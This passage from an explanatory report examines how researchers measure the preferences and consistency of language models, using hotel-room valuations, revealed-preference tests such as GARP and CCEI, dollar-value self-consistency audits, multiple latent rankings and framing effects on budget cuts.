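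|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 / 193 | 116 / 365 | 264 / 241 | 771 |
| Each floor higher | 8 / 28 | 11 / 4 | 11 / 11 | 22 |
| Club access | 1,874 / 1,529 | 1,349 / 1,473 | 849 / 725 | 437 |
| Minibar with alcohol | 325 / 517 | 304 / 211 | 165 / 157 | 226 |
| Smartphone | 1,287 / 1,259 | 377 / 378 | 128 / 190 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 / 1,234 | 712 / 747 | 439 / 403 | 122 |

All three models gave the view less weight than the guests did, and gave the club and free cancellation more. They also gave a higher floor less weight, except for Llama when the rooms were swapped. In the original order, Gemini was closest to the guests, or tied, on every feature except the view. When the rooms were swapped, it was closest on only three of the six features.

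The models may have learned what hotels charge for features rather than what guests think they're worth, which could explain the pattern. According to Revenue Hub's *PolyU Study Finds Room Attribute Preferences Key to Hotel Profit Maximisation*, a summary of the guest survey, the hotel charged HK$980 extra for club access, HK$960 for free cancellation and HK$400 for a harbour view. The guests put the view well ahead of the other two, but every model, in both orders, ranked the three as the hotel priced them. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, and the hotel's club price covered some facilities that the survey left out.

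### How the user's profile and the club's description changed the values

The values above apply when the model knows nothing about the user. With the two user profiles described earlier, GPT-4o valued the club about 80 times as highly for the business traveller as for the student. In the guest survey, business travellers would pay only about 25% more than leisure travellers. The profiles were more extreme than the average guest in either group, so some of the difference between the two ratios is reasonable.

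With the student, GPT-4o and Llama took the cheapest room in more than 95% of pairs. That left fewer than 12 choices in which another feature outweighed price, and some of the resulting values make little sense. Llama's value for club access, for example, was minus HK$190. Gemini always took the cheapest room, so the researchers couldn't fit a logit model. Its choices still put upper limits on its values. For example, if the student gave up only club access to save HK$400, Gemini valued that access at no more than HK$400 on the student's behalf.

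Past choices had similar effects. Three earlier bookings in which the user took the more expensive room multiplied the models' value for the club by 6 to 10, and Llama's value for the view by almost 26. Three cheap bookings lowered the club's value for all three models. Combining the two kinds of information didn't always produce plausible values. For the student, adding three cheap bookings made Llama's values more plausible, with the club at HK$181 and no negative values, but GPT-4o still had negative values for the minibar and a higher floor.

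The description of a feature also affected how much the models valued it. The original prompt said that the club served breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When the researchers cut this detail and mentioned only access to the club, Llama's value for it fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. When they expanded the description of the harbour view with a sentence about famous people's boats and sunsets over the water, Gemini's value for the view almost doubled, and the other two models' values more than quadrupled.

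Reusens and colleagues interpret this as sensitivity to positive framing and warn that hotels could exploit it. That is probably part of the explanation, but the longer description also gave more information, and a guest who learns that the club includes breakfast has a good reason to pay more for it. Isolating the effect of wording would require an experiment with two descriptions of different lengths that promise the same things.

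### Checks on order, wording, currency and temperature

The logit model includes a constant that captures any overall preference for the first or second option. Dividing that constant by the price weight converts the preference into money. For Llama, being listed first was worth about HK$960 in the original run and HK$660 with the rooms swapped, more than a harbour view in both cases. For Gemini, it was worth about HK$100 and HK$150 in the same two runs. GPT-4o leaned slightly towards the second room, by about HK$20 and HK$130.

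The constant removes position bias that is equal across all pairs, but position may matter more when two rooms are close in value. That could be one reason Llama's value for the view fell from HK$511 to HK$193 when the order was swapped. Averaging the results from both orders helps, but a large difference between them is still a reason for caution.

The researchers then rewrote the room descriptions in three ways. Gemini's values stayed fairly close together, GPT-4o's spread further, and Llama's spread so widely that some values for the view, the club and the smartphone became negative. The models kept the same order when the rooms were randomly paired again, and Gemini's values changed little except for the floor. GPT-4o's value for a higher floor fell almost to zero in one run. With only 240 choices, a small weight can depend heavily on which rooms are paired.

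Switching the prompt's prices to US dollars had less effect. Most values stayed similar once converted back, although GPT-4o's value for the club rose above Llama's and Llama preferred lower floors in one run. The researchers also ran each order ten times at a temperature of 0.7, which allows moderate randomness. Llama's results varied most and Gemini's least, and the pooled results resembled those at temperature 0.

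Across these checks, the large differences hold up better than the small ones. Gemini's weight on the club is clearly lower than Llama's, but the data aren't enough to rank Llama's weights on the view and the minibar.

### How firm the human figures are

The human figures come from a 2015 study led by Lorenzo Masiero of the Hong Kong Polytechnic University. According to Revenue Hub, interviewers asked each of 808 guests at one 262-room luxury hotel to choose between two imaginary rooms, six times. Most of the guests were on holiday, and the largest groups came from Britain, Australia and the United States.

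The guests also knew the hotel, and many had already seen the harbour from their rooms, while the models had only a written description. The guests chose for themselves, using pairs that the researchers had designed to give precise estimates, but the models chose for somebody else, using 240 random pairs. Adjusting the guests' figures for inflation raises them by about 18% but doesn't change the pattern.

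A bigger problem is that the guests had no single value for the view. *Asymmetric preference in hotel room choice and implications on revenue management* (Masiero, Pan and Heo, 2016) analysed what appears to be the same survey and took account of each guest's current room. Guests with a city view would pay HK$291 to move to a harbour view, but those who already had one would want HK$1,336 to give it up. For the club, the two figures were HK$290 and HK$594.

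This weakens the claim that models undervalue the view. A model that books a room for a stranger isn't taking a harbour view away from anyone, so the upgrade figure may be the fairer comparison. Gemini's HK$264 is close to that figure, and Llama's first estimate of HK$511 is well above it. The finding about the club is stronger because every model's value exceeds both human figures.

### Signs of a bad fit

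Software will calculate a willingness to pay from almost any set of choices, so researchers need to check the fit before they interpret the result. The clearest warning is a positive weight on price, which means the language model seems to prefer paying more. Gemini's choices produced a positive weight when the user was a business traveller who had booked three expensive rooms. The researchers think Gemini treated a higher price as a sign of comfort. The positive weight made every willingness-to-pay value negative, and they didn't report them.

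A price weight close to zero causes similar trouble even when its sign is right, because the formula divides by it. With the business traveller alone, Gemini's value for the club was HK$92,562, though no room in the experiment cost more than HK$3,200. Kireyev found that Phi-4 Mini, a small Microsoft model, had a price weight of 0.03 with a standard error of 0.14 when the hotels appeared as structured data. He gives no willingness to pay for that version because the weight could easily be zero.

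Low explanatory power is another warning. Reusens and colleagues measure it with McFadden's pseudo-R²:

pseudo-R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the full model / log-likelihood with only the constant)

A score of 0 means the features explain nothing, and a score near 1 means they explain the choices almost perfectly. Averaged over both orders, the scores were 0.63 for Llama, 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.92 for Gemini. The researchers calculated these scores on the same choices they used to fit the weights, so the scores don't show how well the weights would predict new choices. Kireyev tested this with five models. Weights fitted to choices between pairs of hotels correctly predicted between 42% and 52% of choices from new lists of five, where guessing would give 20%.

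Position bias can make a model's value weights unusable. Reusens and colleagues dropped four smaller models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, after finding low explanatory power, choices that followed position, and positive price weights. Kireyev decided in advance to exclude any model that chose the first option less than 15% or more than 85% of the time. Five of his 28 models failed this test, and raising the temperature didn't produce usable weights from any of the five.

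The same model can pass the position check in one experiment and fail it in another. Llama 3.2 3B took the first room every time in Antwerp, but in Kireyev's test it took the first hotel somewhat more than half the time. Researchers therefore need to repeat the check whenever they change the prompt.

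## Testing whether one set of weights explains the choices

A logit model produces weights even for choices that contradict each other, because it treats the contradictions as noise. Before interpreting those weights as values, a researcher should check whether any stable ranking could have produced the choices. Economists can test this using only prices, budgets and purchases.

### Two purchases that contradict each other

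Suppose a model buys two goods on two occasions. When their prices are 1 and 2, it buys 2 units of the first good and 4 of the second, written (2, 4). When the prices are 2 and 1, it buys (4, 2).

| Prices | Cost of (2, 4) | Cost of (4, 2) | Bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 10 | 8 | (2, 4) |
| (2, 1) | 8 | 10 | (4, 2) |

In both purchases, the model paid 10 for one bundle when the other cost 8. One purchase reveals a preference for (2, 4) over (4, 2), and the other reveals the reverse. If the model always prefers more of each good, no stable ranking can explain both choices.

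GARP extends this check to any number of purchases. Let *xₜ* be the bundle the chooser buys at prices *pₜ*. As before, buying it reveals that it is at least as good as any bundle that would have cost no more. These comparisons can form chains, so if *x₁* is at least as good as *x₂*, and *x₂* is at least as good as *x₃*, then *x₁* is at least as good as *x₃*. The choices satisfy GARP if, whenever a chain leads from *xₜ* to *xₛ*:

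*pₛ·xₜ* ≥ *pₛ·xₛ*

In other words, *xₜ* must not have been cheaper than *xₛ* when the chooser bought *xₛ*.

Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 that choices from budgets like these satisfy GARP if and only if they maximise some stable utility function, which gives every bundle a number. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, sets out the theorem with a third equivalent condition, a set of inequalities that a computer can check. Each purchase needs a number *uₜ* for the value of the bundle and a positive number *λₜ* for the value of an extra dollar at the time, such that for every pair of purchases:

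*uₛ* − *uₜ* ≤ *λₜ pₜ*·(*xₛ* − *xₜ*)

In the example, this gives *u₂* − *u₁* ≤ −2*λ₁* and *u₁* − *u₂* ≤ −2*λ₂*. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −2(*λ₁* + *λ₂*), which is impossible because both *λ*s are positive.

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and one inconsistent purchase in a hundred can fail it. The CCEI measures how serious the violations are. It multiplies every budget by a number *e* between 0 and 1, so that a purchase reveals a preference over another bundle only if that bundle would have cost at most *e* times what the chooser spent. The CCEI is the highest *e* at which the violations disappear. In the example, an *e* of 0.8 shrinks both budgets to 8. The rejected bundles then cost the same as the budget instead of less, so the contradiction disappears and the CCEI is 0.8.

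One inconsistent purchase can lower the CCEI of an otherwise consistent chooser, so researchers often report other measures. The Houtman–Maks index is the largest share of purchases that are consistent with one another, which here is one out of two. The money pump index is the share of spending that a trader could extract. Here, a trader could buy each bundle at the prices where it costs 8 and sell it to the model at the prices where it costs 10, making 4 on sales of 20, or 20%.

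### Applying the test to cuts

These tests were designed for goods that can be bought in any quantity, and they are harder to apply to items that must be kept or cut whole. Suppose the community centre has $70,000 and the model drops the ramp. Then the ramp's price rises from $30,000 to $35,000 and the budget rises to $75,000. This time the model keeps the ramp, the books and the event, and drops the inspection and the garden. It could have afforded either set both times, so it has reversed its choice and violated GARP.

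The CCEI is still 1 because both sets cost exactly 70 at the original prices, so shrinking the budget by even a cent removes that comparison and the violation with it. Andrews proves that a CCEI of 1 guarantees GARP if prices are drawn at random from a continuous range and the chooser always spends the whole budget. Cut tasks tend to have round prices and money left over, so researchers should report the number of violations as well as the CCEI.

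The reversal could also mean that the model is indifferent between the two sets. In the second choice, the set without the ramp would have left 5 unspent, which is too little to buy anything on the list. Repeating both prompts would help rule out indifference.

Cuts that pass GARP may still not fit one fixed weight per item. Suppose the centre can afford either the ramp or the books. The model picks the ramp if the event is going ahead, because wheelchair users could then attend, and the books if the event is cancelled. No fixed weights for the ramp and the books fit both choices. But the four packages (the ramp or the books, with or without the event) are all different, so a stable ranking of packages can explain the choices, and they pass GARP. A researcher who wants to report one weight per item has to test for that separately, for example by checking whether the weights predict cuts from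 lists with new combinations of items.

### What a random chooser would score

Two budgets can produce a contradiction only if their budget lines cross. If the model in the first example had 30 to spend at prices (2, 1), anything it bought with the full amount would cost at least 15 at prices (1, 2). It had only 10 to spend at those prices, so no pair of purchases could conflict. Even with the original budgets, picking a random point on each budget line would produce a contradiction only one time in nine.

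A consistency test is harder to pass by luck when it includes more budgets. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 1,055 supermarket customers in China to divide 100 tokens between two risky accounts 22 times, at different exchange rates. The customers' average CCEI was 0.941. Only 1.5% of simulated random choosers scored above 0.9, so the customers' average is good evidence of consistency.

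The researchers also had two years of the same customers' meat and vegetable purchases, where the average CCEI was 0.946, almost the same as in the experiment. As a benchmark, they kept each customer's monthly budgets but shuffled the shares spent on meat and vegetables across months. In the experiment, 77% of customers were more consistent than at least 95% of their own shuffled choices, compared with only 23% in the supermarket. Customers' scores in the two settings were also uncorrelated. There is little reason to assume that a language model's score would carry over from one task to another either.

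Simple rules can also score perfectly on GARP. Someone who always spends half the budget on each of two goods satisfies it, and so does a model that goes down a list and funds each item it can still afford, as long as the order of the list never changes. The model's stable ranking is then just the order of the list.

### GPT-3.5 and the 2023 rationality study

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported the first test of this kind on a GPT model. The researchers told GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, to act as a human decision maker and divide 100 points between two goods in each of 25 decisions with random prices. Four tests used different pairs of goods: two risky assets, money today and money in a month, money for oneself and money for a stranger, and meat and tomatoes. The researchers ran each test 100 times and gave the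 same tasks to 347 people from a representative American sample.

GPT-3.5 satisfied GARP in 81 to 95 of the 100 runs, depending on the goods, and its average CCEI was higher than people's in every case. Among simulated random choosers, 99.9% violated GARP, so the test was hard to pass by chance.

The researchers then changed the presentation without changing the budgets. In one version, they gave prices as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units". In another, they listed 11 bundles from each budget line and asked for the best one. The table gives the average CCEI.

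| Choice | People, original format | GPT-3.5, original format | GPT-3.5, reversed prices | GPT-3.5, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Now or later | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Self or stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat or tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

People also became less consistent in some of the new versions, but GPT-3.5's scores fell further. With reversed prices, the model almost stopped reacting to price in two of the four tests. When dividing money with a stranger, it tended to give more to whichever side had become more expensive. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model fell back on phrases common in its training text, such as an even split, when the format was unfamiliar, but they didn't test that explanation.

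The version with 11 options is the closest of the three to a cut task, because the model picks a whole package. A near-perfect score for dividing points is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would handle a list of items to cut. Newer models may handle all three formats well, so these results are best taken as describing only the older models tested.

### A moral survey with budgets

Seror applied the same tests to moral opinions in October 2024. The models rated five statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements included claims that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings, or to use personal data without consent to benefit society.

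Budget tests assume that more is better, but a respondent may want to agree with a statement only slightly. Seror therefore measured the answers from a starting corner, where every answer is either 0 or 5, and required the model to move a fixed distance away from it:

Σ *pₛ* × |*qₛ* − *oₛ*| = 12

Here *qₛ* is the answer to statement *s*, *oₛ* is its starting value and *pₛ* is its price. One statement had a price of 2 and the others had a price of 1. If every answer starts at 0 and the first statement has the higher price, the model can answer (3, 2, 2, 1, 1), which uses 6 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 12. To agree with the first statement by one more point, the model has to give up two points of agreement with the others. Each model had 160 such rounds (32 corners times five sets of prices), plus one in which it could answer freely.

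The CCEIs were all low, with none above 0.417, partly because each round showed only 100 permitted answers, which might not have included the one a consistent model would have chosen. Seror therefore compared each model with 1,000 random choosers given the same options. Seven of the 39 models beat at least 95% of their random choosers, including versions of Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Llama 3.2 1B and GPT-4o both scored 0.333, but only the Llama model met that 95% threshold, so the comparison matters more than the raw score.

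If all 39 had chosen at random, about two would have passed, so seven is some evidence of structure. But the results table, which lists 37 models, also includes five that did worse than at least about 96% of the random choosers. Their answers may have followed a pattern unrelated to a stable moral ranking. Seror also estimated the ideal answers of the seven that passed, which clustered around the middle of the scale. Random choices from sets this symmetrical would probably produce similar estimates, and he treats these results as secondary.

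### Dollar values that contradict each other

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* reports a more recent and more demanding test. Researchers at Cornell and Georgia Tech gave six models a written description of a user's preferences and asked for dollar values. Sometimes they asked for the most the user would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room. Other times they showed the models two priced offers and asked how much the second price would have to change for the user to be indifferent between them.

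Suppose flight A costs $300 and the model says the user would pay up to $400, while flight B costs $350 and the user would pay up to $500. A is worth $100 more than its price and B is worth $150 more, so B is the better offer by $50. When the model compares the two offers directly, it should therefore say that B could cost $50 more. If *v* is the most the user would pay and *d*(A, B) is the answer to the direct comparison, then:

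*d*(A, B) = [*v*(B) − price of B] − [*v*(A) − price of A]

The researchers call this test P2. Their other test, P1, uses only direct comparisons and checks that they add up. If a third flight, M, is $30 better than A, and B is $20 better than M, then B should be $50 better than A:

*d*(A, B) = *d*(A, M) + *d*(M, B)

Both equations follow if each item has one dollar value and an offer is worth that value minus its price. The values can be anything, so a poor formula for combining features such as flight time and airline can't explain a failure.

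The researchers asked each of 300 questions 15 times and compared the average answers. They counted a contradiction when the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two sides excluded zero. A consistent model should produce contradictions in about 5% of comparisons by chance. The researchers also counted clear reversals, in which a model's answers to the two kinds of question favored different offers.

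| Model | Contradictions in P1 (96 comparisons) | Contradictions in P2 (48 comparisons) | Clear reversals in P2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.1% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39.6% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.2% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6.2% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

In six of the 48 pairs, a shopping tool that used Claude Opus 4.8's maximum prices would have picked a different offer from one that used its direct comparisons. Clear reversals were rarer in P1, where no model had more than four in 96 comparisons.

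Contradictions are easier to detect when a model gives nearly the same answer each time, so the table isn't a ranking of the models by consistency. To measure how inconsistent the answers were, the researchers found the item values that best fitted all of them and calculated the typical remaining error. For Claude Opus 4.8, this error was 4.6% of the price for flights, 1.6% for apartments and 19.9% for hotels. For Qwen, it was 5.0%, 2.8% and 44.9%. Qwen had the fewest detected contradictions but the worst fit for flights and hotels, probably because its answers varied more between repeats.

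Hotels stand out for every model, with errors between 19% and 45%. The hotel questions used only three rooms, each at three prices, so the same three values had to account for many more comparisons. That makes a poor fit more likely if the listed price influences how much a model values a room. The researchers warn against comparing the three categories directly because their designs differed.

The equations also depend on a dollar always being worth the same to the user. That may not be true when the budget is nearly spent, so the audit doesn't cover the situation a cut task creates. A version for cuts would need to compare answers at the same budget, for example by asking which items to drop and then offering pairs of packages that fit the budget.

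### How a model can pass one test and fail the other

GPT-3.5's near-perfect CCEI is compatible with the contradictions in newer models. GARP tests check whether choices follow one preference order, usually within a single format, while the audit checks whether the dollar amounts agree across formats.

Suppose a model has a fixed value for every flight, but halves the difference whenever it compares two offers directly. For the flights above, it would answer that B could cost $25 more, when its own maximum prices imply $50. It would still choose the better offer in every pair, so its choices would pass GARP. Its direct comparisons would also add up, because half of $30 plus half of $20 is half of $50. But it would fail P2 for every pair of offers that differ in value.

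The tests also differ in strictness. A set of purchases passes GARP if any well-behaved utility function fits it, and when the number of budgets is limited, a wide range of functions will fit. The audit requires two averages to be equal, and with enough repeats it can detect a difference of a few dollars. No published study seems to have run both tests on the same models and items, so nobody knows how often a current model would pass one and fail the other.

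For a cut task, passing GARP may be enough to show that a model consistently ranks the ramp above the garden in one format. The model must also pass the stronger test before we can claim that it values the ramp at a specific dollar amount.

### More than one ranking in the same model

A model that drops the ramp in about half of its repeats may be close to indifferent, or it may switch between two firm rankings, one that puts access first and one that puts safety first. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) looked for this kind of switching in seven open-weight models. The models had to choose one option from each pair, with no prices or budgets. They picked the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, or the person a runaway car should hit.

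They began with a rule that must hold if a model has one ranking and the same amount of noise affects every option. If it picks *i* over *j* at least half the time, and *j* over *k* at least half the time, then:

P(*i* over *k*) ≥ the larger of P(*i* over *j*) and P(*j* over *k*)

In nearly every case, the models broke this rule far more often than chance would explain, even when the researchers kept the prompt and the order of the options fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman before the athlete.

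Even with a single ranking, Thurstone's model with separate variances can break the rule if one option is much noisier than the others. But it can't produce a full circle like the one with the athlete, because the option with the higher mean always wins more than half the time.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a version of Bradley–Terry with up to five rankings. For each choice, the model draws ranking *k* with probability *πₖ*, then either picks at random, with probability *αₖ*, or uses the strengths *θ* from that ranking:

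P(*i* over *j*) = Σ *πₖ* [ *αₖ*/2 + (1 − *αₖ*) / (1 + e^−(*θᵢₖ* − *θⱼₖ*)) ]

The count weights each ranking by how often the model used it, so two equally common rankings count as 2 and a 90–10 split counts as about 1.4. On the car dilemmas, the count was 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B, 3.9 for GPT-OSS 20B and 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The last figure is less certain because the method became unreliable with five rankings in simulations.

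Adding rankings to a model never worsens its fit to the data used for fitting, so the researchers also predicted choices between pairs they had left out. The version with several rankings predicted these choices at least as well as the single-ranking versions in most cases. It improved most on the car dilemmas and the half-lives, and little or not at all on many of the others.

Questions about half-lives have right answers, so a model that produces several rankings of them doesn't necessarily have several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B also produced several rankings of cities. It put Denver third out of 50 in two of them, which together accounted for 41% of its choices, and 41st in its most common one. This looks more like confusion about Denver than a difference in values.

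In a cut task, averaging over rankings could give the ramp and the inspection similar weights even if every answer strongly favoured one of them. A manager who asks once would get one of those answers, not the average. Changing the ramp's price can help distinguish a model that switches between firm rankings from one that is nearly indifferent. A small discount should make the nearly indifferent model more likely to keep the ramp, but have little effect on the one that switches.

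### Training models to be consistent

Checking for contradictions doesn't require correct answers, and Andrews proposes using such checks for both evaluation and training. A developer would generate many budget problems, record the model's choices and calculate 1 − CCEI. That number could be a test score, or a penalty during training that pushes the model towards choices that one utility function can explain. Andrews proposes similar penalties for probabilities that are inconsistent with each other and for investments under uncertainty.

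GARP is an attractive test because, by Afriat's theorem, a model's choices satisfy it exactly when a stable utility function could explain them. If the model passes, no further test of the same choices could rule out such a function. Andrews recommends keeping the model's role fixed within each batch of problems, because a model has no reason to choose the same way for a student as for a banker. He also suggests including several descriptions of the same problem in a batch, so that contradictions caused by wording count against the model. He expects the test to reveal more if it uses more goods and budgets than the 2023 GPT study did.

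Andrews reports no experiments, so it isn't known whether such training would work or carry over to tasks about what to cut. It could also reward a model for ignoring what the user wants, since always spending half the budget on each good would bring the penalty to zero. Andrews acknowledges that a perfectly coherent model could have terrible objectives, and says the penalties should supplement other training signals, not replace them.

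### Consistent choices that differ from people's

A model can choose more consistently than people and still weigh outcomes differently. In the 2023 study, Chen and colleagues estimated how much weight people and GPT-3.5 put on their own payment when dividing money with a stranger, where 1 means complete selfishness and 0.5 means equal concern for both. The estimate was 0.735 for people and 0.512 for GPT-3.5. Although GPT-3.5 had the higher CCEI, using its choices to predict how people share money would have greatly overestimated their generosity.

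The mismatch is different in the car dilemmas, where Gemma 4 31B followed a single ranking but people's choices needed about three. Gemma's ranking favored children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. The most common human ranking, with 59% of the weight, resembled Gemma's (correlation 0.68). Another, with 26%, was roughly the opposite, favoring doctors and executives over children and pregnant women. Gemma was the most consistent of the seven models on these dilemmas, and nothing in its choices corresponded to this opposing ranking.

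## Rewording the task

A manager can ask a model which items to drop from the community centre's list, or which ones to keep. If the model ends up keeping different items depending on the question, weights estimated from one wording may not hold for the other.

Only one experiment seems to have reworded a budget problem for both people and models. The rest of the evidence comes from risky choices, a vote, moral and legal dilemmas, and choices between tasks. That evidence shows how strongly wording can affect a model, but not how much wording would affect what a model cuts.

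### One change at a time

A framing test keeps the items, costs, budget and outcomes fixed and changes one feature of the prompt. For the community centre, a researcher could compare these versions:

| Feature | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Cut or keep | Asks which items to drop | Asks which items to keep |
| Lost or saved | "Without the ramp, 40 wheelchair users can't get in" | "With the ramp, 40 wheelchair users can get in" |
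| Existing plan or blank page | The current plan leaves out the ramp | The centre has no plan yet |
| Item order | The ramp comes first | The ramp comes last |
| Answer format | A written reply | A form with "keep" or "drop" for each item |

Asking a model what to cut is a different task from asking it what to keep, because stopping too early leaves spending too high in the first case and too low in the second. To avoid this, the researcher can show the model the same six affordable packages each time and describe each one either by what it drops or by what it keeps. Any difference in the model's choices must then come from the description.

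Item order needs more than two versions. With five items, moving the top item to the bottom after each run produces five orders, and every item appears once in each position.

### Separating wording from noise

A model may give different answers to the same prompt, so some of the difference between two wordings is noise. Suppose two answers to the "cut" prompt differ on 2 of 25 items on average (8%), and an answer to the "cut" prompt differs from one to the "keep" prompt on 5 items (20%). The wording then accounts for about 3 items, or 12 percentage points.

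This subtraction assumes that answers to the "keep" prompt also differ from each other by 8%. If they differ by 24%, the average noise is 16%, and the wording accounts for only 4 points. The researcher therefore has to run both prompts more than once.

The algebra shows what the corrected score measures. Let *p* be the chance that the model keeps an item under one wording and *q* the chance under the other. Two answers to different prompts disagree about the item with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Two answers to the same prompt disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) or 2*q*(1 − *q*), depending on the wording. Subtracting the average of these two from the first gives:

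*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) − [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] = (*p* − *q*)²

The score is the average of this square over all the items. On the list of 25, a score of 12 points could mean that 3 items switch completely between kept and dropped, or that 12 items each become 50 points more or less likely to stay. These are very different results for a manager, so the researcher should also report *p* and *q* for each item.

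If the researcher turns off the model's randomness, repeated runs will almost always match, so the measured noise will be close to zero. Any harmless rewording that changes an answer will then look like a framing effect. In that case, a paraphrase that changes the words but not the emphasis is a better baseline.

In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) used paraphrases in this way. They gave three small open models pairs of options from moral dilemmas, medical emergencies, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. They rewrote each problem to emphasise different values, to stress short-term or long-term effects, or to make one option more vivid. Each cell in the table shows the share of decisions that changed after this rewriting, followed by the share that changed after a plain paraphrase.

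| What the rewriting changed | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values emphasised | 39.9% / 18.0% | 36.3% / 21.4% | 47.2% / 21.5% |
| Short or long term | 30.2% / 23.3% | 23.0% / 15.9% | 37.9% / 19.8% |
| Vividness | 17.4% / 18.5% | 8.6% / 11.3% | 14.0% / 14.0% |

The paper's main result is that 28.6% of decisions changed when the task was reframed. Plain paraphrases changed about 18%, so more than half of those changes may not be due to framing. Vivid language had no more effect than a paraphrase.

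Even the corrected figures probably overstate the effect of ordinary rewording, because the researchers wrote the value-laden versions to favour the option the model had rejected. Some versions also seem to change the facts. In one example, a post with "harmful ideology" became "a contested idea raising an open debate", and a moderator could reasonably remove the first and leave the second up.

### Choosing and rejecting

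The difference between cutting and keeping has a counterpart in research on people. In *Choosing versus Rejecting* (1993), the psychologist Eldar Shafir described two parents in a custody dispute. One was average in every respect. The other had stronger good and bad points: a very close relationship with the child and a good income, but also a lot of work travel and minor health problems. When Shafir asked who should get custody, 64% of people chose the second parent. When he asked who should be denied custody, 55% chose the same parent. These shares add up to 119%, but would add up to 100% if rejecting one parent were equivalent to choosing the other.

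Shafir's explanation was that people look for reasons in favour of an option when they choose and reasons against it when they reject. People may therefore choose an option with plenty of both in one task and reject it in the other. The ramp may be such an option, since it has an obvious benefit and the highest price on the list. If so, people would keep it more often when asked what to keep, and cut it more often when asked what to cut.

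Later evidence is less favourable. In *Accentuation and Compatibility* (2021), Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 people. Two problems showed a similar effect, two showed the opposite, and four showed none. People may therefore not treat the ramp differently in the two tasks, and a model that does may not be copying a human habit. To find out, researchers would have to give both tasks to both people and models.

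### Keeping the existing split

People also tend to stick with an existing plan, which William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser called status-quo bias in 1988. In one of their problems, a highway safety commission has to divide its research money between cars and roads. It can give 60% to cars and 40% to roads, or split the money equally.

Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, gave this problem to 377 people through a chatbot. Some people heard that one of the splits was already in place, while others heard of no existing split. Combining the counts in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, which reports the same experiment, gives these totals:

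| Existing split | Chose 50–50 | Chose 60–40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 102 (78%) | 28 (22%) |
| 50–50 | 117 (85%) | 20 (15%) |
| 60–40 | 56 (51%) | 54 (49%) |

Making 60–40 the existing split raised its share from 22% to 49%. The effect on 50–50 was much smaller because most people already preferred it. At the top row's rate, about 107 of the 137 people in the middle row would have chosen 50–50 anyway.

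An equal split is popular in other budget studies too. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) reports the budgets people chose as their ideal. With four or five categories, the most common choice was an equal split. With three, it was 40–30–30, which is as close to equal as multiples of ten allow.

Pilli and Nallur then asked GPT-4.1 to answer as each participant would, with randomness turned off. When 50–50 was the existing split, it predicted 50–50 for all 137 people, whether or not it also saw the person's background and earlier conversation. This is weak evidence of a status-quo effect in the model, because a model that always preferred an equal split would give the same 137 answers.

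In the 60–40 case, GPT-4.1 predicted 50–50 for 67 people and 60–40 for 43, so the existing split shifted some of its predictions away from equality. These totals are fairly close to the human ones, but even with the full conversation, the model predicted the right choice for only 55 of the 110 people, no better than a coin toss.

The instructions also changed the size of the effect. When Pilli and Nallur told GPT-4.1 to act like a human who was highly susceptible to such biases, its predictions followed the existing split almost every time, much more often than people did. A researcher who wants human-like cuts can't just tell the model to show human biases, because it may exaggerate them.

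The three versions of the budget problem don't offer exactly the same options. The version with no existing split gives both sets of percentages. The version that starts from 60–40 offers to "decrease auto program by 10%" and raise the road programme by the same amount. A literal 10% cut to a programme with 60% of the money would leave it with 54%, not 50%. Most people probably understood the intended meaning, but a cleaner test would describe the options identically in every version and add one sentence about the current split.

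### Lives saved and lives lost

In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease that threatened 600 people. People tended to prefer a programme that would certainly save 200 to a gamble with the same average result. When told instead that 400 would certainly die under the same programme, people tended to prefer the gamble.

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tests whether models become less sensitive to this wording when they can read more about the options. Its four scenarios involved a disease, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Each offered a safe option that kept a third of what was at risk and a gamble that kept everything or nothing. Depending on the condition, a model either had no information cards or could open at most two, three or four of seven before choosing. The cards covered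 topics such as cost, timing and the worst case.

The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option under gain wording than under loss wording.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
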